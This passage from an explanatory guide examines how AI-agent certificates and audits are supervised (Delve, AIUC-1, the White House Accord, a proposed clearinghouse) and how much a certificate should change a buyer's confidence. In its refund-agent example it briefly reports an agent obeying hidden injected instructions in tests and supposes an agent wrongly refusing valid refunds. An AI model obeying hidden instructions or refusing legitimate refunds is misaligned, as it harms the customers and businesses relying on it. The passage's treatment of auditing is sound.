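If the accusations are true, the audit firms should have been the first to stop the process. The accountant who signs a SOC 2 report is supposed to design the tests and reach her own conclusions. A firm that signed dozens of these reports would have seen company after company with no lost customers and no incidents.

The next check is the state board that licenses accountants. The Washington State Board of Accountancy, for example, can suspend or revoke a licence, order further training or impose a fine. NASBA's *State Board Collaboration with Federal Agencies* explains that boards can also act on the findings of federal agencies. But someone usually has to notice a problem and complain, and SOC 2 reports are confidential. A buyer who read one report couldn't see that 258 others had the same results, which emerged only after a leak.

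If Delve describes itself accurately, it is outside this system, because a company that only sells software and introduces clients to auditors has no audit licence for a board to revoke.

For ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, by contrast, an accreditation body should inspect the certifier. Inc. reports an allegation that Delve sent work to unaccredited overseas firms. An accreditation body wouldn't inspect a certifier that had never applied for accreditation, but a buyer could have searched the public CertSearch database and found that the accreditation was missing.

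DeepDelver's company lost several sales because potential customers asked for evidence behind the report, such as the penetration test, which the company had paid for but never received. Other customers accepted the report without reading it. The company also bears some responsibility, because DeepDelver admits that it knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and kept quiet while this helped it sell.

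### AIUC's five roles

The startup behind the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and approves the audit firms. It also sells insurance for AI agents. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports Zack Korman's criticism that there are conflicts of interest at every step.

AIUC earns more if more companies get certified, so it has a reason to write requirements that most applicants can meet and to be lenient about borderline test results. Its approved audit firms also compete for clients, and a firm that reported problems too readily might lose work. If AIUC removed a lenient audit firm, it might lose the clients the firm brings in.

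The article's closest comparison is with credit rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose bonds they rate. This arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

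AIUC's founders reply that their insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because the losses from a bad agent would fall on AIUC. The rating agencies, by contrast, didn't have to compensate investors when a highly rated bond failed. An insurer also learns from claims which failures are expensive, and could use that knowledge to improve its tests.

How well the reply works depends on who suffers the loss. Suppose AIUC earns £60,000 a year from Tarnbrook in fees and premiums, and a flaw in the refund agent has a 5% chance each year of causing an insured loss of £2 million. The expected loss is £100,000 a year, so AIUC would lose money on average unless Tarnbrook fixed the flaw. But if the flaw makes the agent wrongly refuse £40 refunds to customers who write clumsy English, few of them will make a claim that reaches an insurer, and AIUC could insure the agent profitably for years.

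The incentive also weakens if Tarnbrook buys the certificate without the insurance, or if AIUC passes most of the risk to other insurers. An insurer can also charge a higher premium to cover a risky agent, which protects the insurer but not the agent's users.

AIUC-1 is better than an ordinary audit in one respect, because AIUC runs the tests itself and Tarnbrook can't look for a more lenient tester within the scheme. Tarnbrook can still choose among the approved audit firms. But no independent body routinely repeats AIUC's tests, so the scheme has no equivalent of Gujarat's backchecks.

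Such a body could repeat a random fifth of the tests each year and publish how often its results differed from AIUC's. It would need a saved copy of the exact version of the system that AIUC tested, and it would have to allow for chance. If AIUC found 8 wrong answers in 1,000 and the second tester found 11, the difference could easily be due to chance, but a result of 60 should be investigated.

### Who may audit under the White House Accord?

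Stan reports that the six companies in the White House Accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. But Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the Accord names no auditors. The Accord also doesn't set out who would be qualified.

Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, says the Accord has a critical gap because it doesn't define what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. For instance, one might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was assessing, and limit the assessment to the areas where those controls were strongest.

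Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work. The qualifications would be hard to set. An accountant knows how to examine records and internal controls, while a specialist in AI testing knows how to attack a model. Desai says neither is automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system, so an audit would often need both.

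In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also asks for rules. He argues that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't.

Both firms sell audits to technology companies and would probably gain from rules that kept out cheaper competitors. Schellman was the first AIUC-1 auditor and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If Anthropic chose Schellman under the Accord, Desai's own proposal would require the firm to disclose that relationship.

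Their complaint is still fair, because Gujarat's auditors did sell audits for less than the measurements cost. But Gujarat also showed that a list of qualifications wouldn't be enough.

### Four ways to supervise auditors

Proposals for better supervision differ in who appoints the auditor, who pays, and who can stop a bad auditor from working. The table compares four of these proposals with the Gujarat reform.

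| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays the auditor | Who can exclude a bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation, as for ISO/IEC 42001 | The audited company | The audited company | An accreditation body, though certifiers may work without accreditation |
| An "auditor of auditors", as for public companies' accounts | The audited company | The audited company | The oversight board; state boards can also act on its findings |
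| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | A fund from industry fees | The clearinghouse, under government oversight |
| UK roadmap | The audited company | The audited company | Nobody, under the roadmap itself |
| Gujarat reform | Researchers, at random | A central pool | The pollution regulator |

Accreditation is the easiest safeguard to extend to AI because the institutions already exist. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, and a certifier that loses its accreditation can keep selling certificates to customers who don't check whether it is accredited.

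In 2002, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. A similar board for AI could compare many reports from the same audit firm, as DeepDelver did with the leaked reports, and demand the working papers behind them. Unlike an accreditation body, the board could also shut a firm out of the market if the law required companies to use registered auditors.

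The companies would still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt this. Gujarat already had such a rule, and its audits were still unreliable. The FRONTIER Act, the bill on frontier models, takes a similar approach to the PCAOB's. The government would license the verifiers, and the largest developers would hire them.

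The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (28 September 2026) comes closest to the Gujarat reform. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from industry and assign an auditor to each audit. If Tarnbrook's supplier wanted an audit, it would pay into the clearinghouse's fund and accept whichever auditor it was assigned. That auditor couldn't win more work by being lenient, unless the clearinghouse rewarded leniency.

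Because the fees are opt-in, a developer that expected a bad result could stay out, and the public would see audits mainly from developers that expected to do well. Gujarat's system was compulsory, and plants could be closed for not complying, but about 30% of the plants in the experiment still filed no audit report in a given year. Some of them disputed that the law applied to them. Customers or insurers might press AI developers to join, but a legal duty would be more reliable.

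Another difficulty is finding enough auditors. In the first year of the experiment, 42 firms audited plants in the sample. Far fewer organisations can examine a frontier model, and several of them already work with the developers. A clearinghouse with only three suitable firms to choose from might have to send the same one back every year, or send one with a conflict of interest.

The clearinghouse might also come under political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so it wants private auditors to do the work under public supervision. But a federal body would still assign and accredit those auditors, and critics already fear White House influence over NIST's model-testing centre. The clearinghouse could reduce this risk by assigning auditors at random from a public list, so that nobody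 could choose a friendly auditor for a particular developer.

The UK roadmap, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in September 2025, mainly aims to build up the market for outside AI assurance, but also considers ways of raising quality. The department estimated that the whole UK AI assurance market could grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to over £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI come down. Growth of about 30% a year for 11 years would bring in many inexperienced auditors and make supervision more important.

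The roadmap is a policy paper with no legal force. The government's website now labels it as first published under the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026. The label doesn't mean the roadmap has been withdrawn, but buyers can't be sure that the new government will carry out the plans in it.

AIUC or an accreditation body could start backchecks before any government acts, by paying a second laboratory to repeat some of the tests. This would not change who chooses the original auditor. Duflo and colleagues would expect it to achieve less than their full reform, because lenient auditors would still attract clients. But the second laboratory could find out how often the first results were wrong, which nobody in Gujarat could measure until the engineering colleges took their own samples.

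## How much should a certificate change a buyer's mind?

A certificate should raise a buyer's confidence in a vendor only if good vendors are more likely than bad ones to hold it. That difference varies widely between schemes, and researchers have found at least one in which bad vendors were more likely to be certified.

### The calculation

Suppose the furniture shop is choosing among 100 vendors of refund agents. Seventy of them are sound, meaning their agents would work well enough for the shop, but the shop can't tell which. If it picked a vendor at random, it would have a 70% chance of getting a sound one.

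Now suppose that 60% of the sound vendors and 40% of the unsound ones hold a certificate. That makes 42 sound holders and 12 unsound ones, so a certified vendor has a 42 in 54 chance of being sound, or 78%. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows show how the result changes when different shares of vendors hold the certificate.

| Sound vendors certified | Unsound vendors certified | Chance that a certified vendor is sound | Chance that an uncertified vendor is sound |
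|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (42 of 70) | 40% (12 of 30) | 78% | 61% |
| 60% (42 of 70) | 10% (3 of 30) | 93% | 51% |
| 30% (21 of 70) | 60% (18 of 30) | 54% | 80% |

In the last row, the shop would do better to avoid certified vendors. This could happen if the certifier checked very little and unsound vendors wanted the certificate more than sound ones did, perhaps because they had no reputation to rely on.

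The same results follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

odds after = odds before × (share of sound vendors certified ÷ share of unsound vendors certified)

The shop starts with odds of 70 to 30 that the vendor is sound. In the first row the ratio in brackets is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, which raises the odds to 105 to 30, or a 78% chance. Only the ratio matters, so a certificate held by 6% of sound vendors and 4% of unsound ones would also raise the chance to 78%. A ratio of 1 would leave it at 70%.

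### TRUSTe's privacy seals

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, which certified their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined about half a million popular websites to find out whether those with the seal were safer.

He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave every sign-up form a new email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that websites offered and look for spyware.

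| | With the TRUSTe seal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share that were untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

About 0.17% of trustworthy sites held the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, a ratio of about 0.45. A visitor who saw the seal should have lowered her estimate of the probability that the site was trustworthy from 97.5% to 94.6%. The result held when Edelman controlled for each site's popularity, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail.

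TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants told it, and charged them up to $7,999 a year. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints about certified sites and concluded that none required a site to change anything. TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how much email a site could send or what software it could offer, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The study is therefore strong evidence that the seal was a poor guide to what visitors cared about, but weak evidence that certified sites broke TRUSTe's rules.

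TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when it first circulated, replying that 12% of applicants failed and all the others had to make changes before getting the seal. But if the applicants were much worse than average to begin with, TRUSTe could reject 12%, improve the rest and still certify a worse group than the sites that never applied.

The seal's quality also seems to have declined. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. Edelman judged the earlier members by how they behaved later, so this comparison is rougher. He suggests that an early group of good members gives a seal a reputation that worse companies can later exploit. Buyers of AI should therefore be careful about inferring much from the well-known companies that were first to get a new certificate.

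BBBOnLine, a stricter rival, did better. Only three of its 287 certified sites (1%) were untrustworthy. At the average rate there would have been about seven, so the difference could be luck. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. It also had a backlog, issued only 631 privacy certificates and eventually stopped taking applications.

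### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, certifies that an organisation has basic defences against common attacks from the internet. It covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, protection against malicious software, and security updates. For the basic certificate, the organisation answers a questionnaire that a certifier reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of its systems.

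The most striking evidence comes from insurance. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the UK government commissioned, quotes a National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) figure that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. In October 2024 a government minister gave a newer figure of 92% and said the government could now prove that the scheme improved security.

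If 50 in 1,000 uncertified organisations made a claim each year, an 80% reduction would mean that 10 in 1,000 certified ones did. A certificate that separated organisations this well would resemble the 93% row of the table. But the figures don't prove that certification caused the difference. Only about 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, and those that sought one may already have been more careful.

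Pye Tait Consulting asked 606 current and former certificate holders how fully they would have put the five kinds of control in place without the scheme. Their average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. The evaluation warns that people may overestimate how careful they would have been. But if the answers are even roughly right, the certificate mostly identified careful organisations and did less to make them careful.

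Whether certification makes vendors careful or careful vendors seek certification matters more to the government than to most buyers. If the furniture shop picks a certified vendor and suffers fewer breaches, it benefits either way. The cause does matter if the shop tells its existing vendor to get certified, because the vendor may then change very little. The certificate also adds less information if the shop already knows what explains the difference, such as the vendor having a good security team.

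Organisations that didn't choose certification for themselves would provide better evidence of whether it improves security. The NCSC describes a large wealth management company that asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, after which security incidents fell by around 80%. Self-selection is less of a problem in this case, but the NCSC gives no comparison group, and the company may have improved its security in other ways at the same time.

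The scheme's controls could plausibly make a certified company more secure. Pye Tait Consulting cites research by Such and colleagues, who in 2019 identified 137 weaknesses, each affecting at least one of 20 small and medium-sized companies. The controls fully dealt with 69% of them and partly dealt with another 29%. No equivalent list of controls is known to prevent most of the ways an AI agent can fail.

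### Pollution and workplace injuries

ISO 14001 is a closer comparison to ISO/IEC 42001 because both are management standards. It requires a company to set environmental objectives, train staff and audit itself, but doesn't limit how much the company pollutes.

*The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (King, Lenox and Terlaak, 2005) studied 7,899 American factories between 1995 and 2001. It compared the toxic waste each factory reported with the amount expected for its size and industry. Certified factories were more likely to have a working environmental management system, and factories with such a system tended to improve the following year. But certified factories produced more waste for their size than their industry peers.

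*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found a more favourable result among over 3,000 facilities that the US Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The difference remained after accounting for each facility's record and for the possibility that facilities likely to improve were the ones that sought certification.

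The two results are compatible. A certified factory might cut its emissions from 100 tonnes to 85 while a similar uncertified one goes from 60 to 57, so the certified factory has improved more but is still dirtier. A buyer who wants an improving supplier could reasonably prefer the certified factory, but one who wants the cleanest supplier today should not. King and colleagues point out that poor performers have more reason to adopt a management standard if it helps them improve, which makes the certificate less useful for identifying the best performers.

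Other research is mixed. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) linked certification to less on-site pollution at large makers of transport equipment, but not at small ones. *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance* (Erauskin‐Tolosa, Zubeltzu‐Jaka and colleagues, 2020) called earlier findings "scattered and inconclusive".

The most encouraging study of a management certificate concerns workplace safety. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data. They found that workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification under the safety standard OHSAS 18001, so they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed. Certification reduced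 cases of injury and illness by an estimated 20%.

A management certificate can therefore identify better companies and improve them, even when the standard sets no limit on harm. We don't yet know whether an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does either.

### The case for relying on AI certificates

Buyers could avoid the most disorganised vendors by choosing only certified ones, because a vendor with no list of its AI systems, no logs and nobody responsible for complaints would struggle to pass a proper ISO/IEC 42001 audit. King and colleagues' finding that certified factories were more likely to have a working system supports this. But certified organisations can still lack basic controls. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organisations that had an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the basic controls in Cyber Essentials.

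Certificates also save buyers some of the work of checking suppliers. In the same evaluation, 48% of Cyber Essentials users said they spent less time checking a potential supplier that had the basic certificate, and 59% said so for the Plus certificate. The saving may be smaller for AI products, since vendors under the same scheme can set themselves different pass marks. It is also hard to tell whether buyers end up with better suppliers. Among users who managed supplier risk through Cyber Essentials, 8% had noticed fewer incidents, 35% hadn't, and 57% couldn't say.

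Finally, insurers and large customers can use a certificate to make vendors improve. Government contracts were the main reason 35% of Cyber Essentials users first got certified. Kirbys, a small law firm in Yorkshire, reported that the certificate made it easier to buy separate cyber insurance. A refund agent's vendor would find it harder to ignore its insurer's request for better logs than a request from one furniture shop.

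A buyer learns less from a certificate that every vendor must have. If 95% of sound vendors and 90% of unsound ones got certified to keep their contracts, a certificate would raise the chance that a vendor was sound only from 70% to 71%. The requirement would then be worthwhile only if getting certified improved vendors, as it seems to have done for workplace safety.

### The case against

Critics worry most that certificates give buyers false comfort, and a simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the shop could run its own trial, which would expose half the unsound vendors and pass all the sound ones. Of the original 100 vendors, 70 sound and 15 unsound ones would pass, so a vendor that passed would have an 82% chance of being sound. If the shop relied instead on a certificate held by 60% of sound vendors and 40% of unsound ones, the chance would be only 78%. A shop that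 skipped the trial because the vendor was certified would therefore be worse off than if the certificate didn't exist. If the shop used both, the chance would rise to about 88%, provided the trial exposed unsound vendors equally well whether or not they were certified.

A second objection is that certification becomes box-ticking, with companies producing documents for the auditor and changing little else. This happened with TRUSTe's seals, and the false pollution readings in Gujarat show that it can happen even when auditors are qualified. But box-ticking alone would not explain the fall in injuries under OHSAS 18001. The objection applies most strongly to schemes that rely on what companies report about themselves and rarely act on complaints.

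The lack of outcome data is a harder objection to answer. Viswanathan and colleagues had two decades of certificates and a government count of injuries. Researchers have published no comparable study of AI certificates, and ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old. An insurer that covered certified and uncertified agents under the same policy could start to provide this data by publishing the claim rates for both, along with the number of conversations each agent handled.

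Without such data, a buyer has to guess the ratio. A cautious guess is 1 to 2 for a certificate that covers only how a vendor manages AI, which would move the shop's confidence from 70% to between 70% and 82%. A ratio of 2 to 4 seems reasonable for a certificate that includes recent outside tests of the product the shop will use, which would raise its confidence to between 82% and 90%. If the shop would make the same decision at both ends of the range, it doesn't need to know the exact ratio.

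### Reading a certificate for a refund agent

The higher range applies only if the tests covered the right product. Suppose Tarnbrook shows the shop a certificate issued in May 2026 under a scheme that requires outside tests every three months. Tarnbrook also shares a summary of the tests under a confidentiality agreement. The shop plans to sign a contract on 5 December.

| | Certificate and test summary | What the shop will use |
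|---|---|---|
| Scope | Refund Agent 3.2, text chat in English | Refund Agent 3.4, text chat in English |
| Model | The supplier's April 2026 version | The supplier's October 2026 version |
| Tools and permissions | Looks up orders; refunds up to £200 | The same, and can also cancel deliveries |
| Tests | 8 wrong answers to 1,000 policy questions; obeyed 3 of 600 hidden instructions | The same risks, plus customers who write clumsy English |
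| Exclusions | Attachments; tools that clients add; unequal treatment of customers | Customers will send photographs of damaged sofas |
| Last retest | 18 August 2026 | The next was due by 18 November |
| Auditor | Chosen by Tarnbrook and approved by the scheme's owner | The shop has no say |

The scope is specific enough to check, which is a good sign. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that a vague scope such as "the agent" usually means the certificate won't cover what the buyer uses. A vendor's marketing can still make a specific scope unclear. *ISO 42001 in the Wild* (2026), an article by Aguardic, which sells AI governance software, gives the example of MasterControl, a maker of quality management software. MasterControl got an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in July 2025. It later described the platform behind a new AI tool as "developed in alignment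 with" the standard, which doesn't establish whether an auditor looked at the tool.

The next two rows are more worrying. Tarnbrook changed the model after the August retest, so all the test results are for a model the shop won't use. The agent's new ability to cancel deliveries is also untested. The certificate excludes tools that clients add, so it wouldn't cover this ability even if the model were the same.

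The test results are useful but incomplete. At eight wrong answers in 1,000, a shop with 20,000 conversations a month would get about 160 wrong answers a month, if each conversation included one such question. The three hidden instructions could have cost at most £200 each, provided the payment system enforced that limit. But the shop expects to receive photographs, and the testers sent none, so they didn't test instructions hidden in images.

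The missing November retest may have an innocent explanation, such as a delay in writing the report. Tarnbrook should be able to show when the test took place and whether it used the October model. The shop should also ask the auditor or the scheme's owner to confirm that the certificate is still valid, and find out whether the auditor has done other paid work for Tarnbrook.

The certificate is decent evidence that Tarnbrook lets outsiders test its work and fixes the problems they find, but it is weak evidence about the agent the shop is about to install. The shop should use the lower range, 70% to 82%, until it sees a retest of the new version.

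### How much more evidence to ask for

Further checks are worth paying for when they would save more, on average, than they cost. Suppose an unsound agent would cost the furniture shop £3,000 before the shop noticed and switched it off. At a 78% chance of soundness, the expected loss is about £670. An outside test that exposed half of all unsound agents would save about £330 on average, so the shop shouldn't pay £5,000 for one.

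The shop has cheaper options. It can ask Tarnbrook for the latest retest and a written promise to announce model changes. Aguardic also suggests asking for redacted examples of real records, such as the approval of a model upgrade or the review of an incident. A vendor that manages its AI properly should already have these. The shop's staff could then hold a few hundred trial conversations with the agent, including some in clumsy English and some with photographs. After the launch, they could keep the £200 limit and check a sample of refunds and refusals every week.

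Now suppose a bank wants an agent that can make payments of up to £50,000, and an unsound agent would cost it £2 million. Even if the agent has a 93% chance of being sound, the expected loss is about £133,000. A £50,000 test that exposed half of all unsound agents would cut that loss by about £67,000, so the bank should buy it. The test would cost more than it saved only if the chance of soundness were already above 95%.

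The bank should choose and pay the testers itself, and have them attack the agent in a copy of the bank's systems, with the same tools and permissions the agent would have in live use. It should see the full test records, including failures and repairs, and the vendor's history of incidents. The contract should bar the vendor from putting a changed model into use until the bank has retested it. Because even these tests could miss a rare failure, the bank should start the agent on a small share of payments, have a person approve the large ones, and make sure its staff can stop the agent at once.

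Money is a poor measure when the agent could injure someone. A hospital that uses AI to sort emergency patients would also need evidence from patients like its own, including how often the software missed an emergency in each age group. The hospital should first run the software alongside its nurses without letting it affect care, and compare the software's rankings with the nurses' rankings and with what later happened to the patients.
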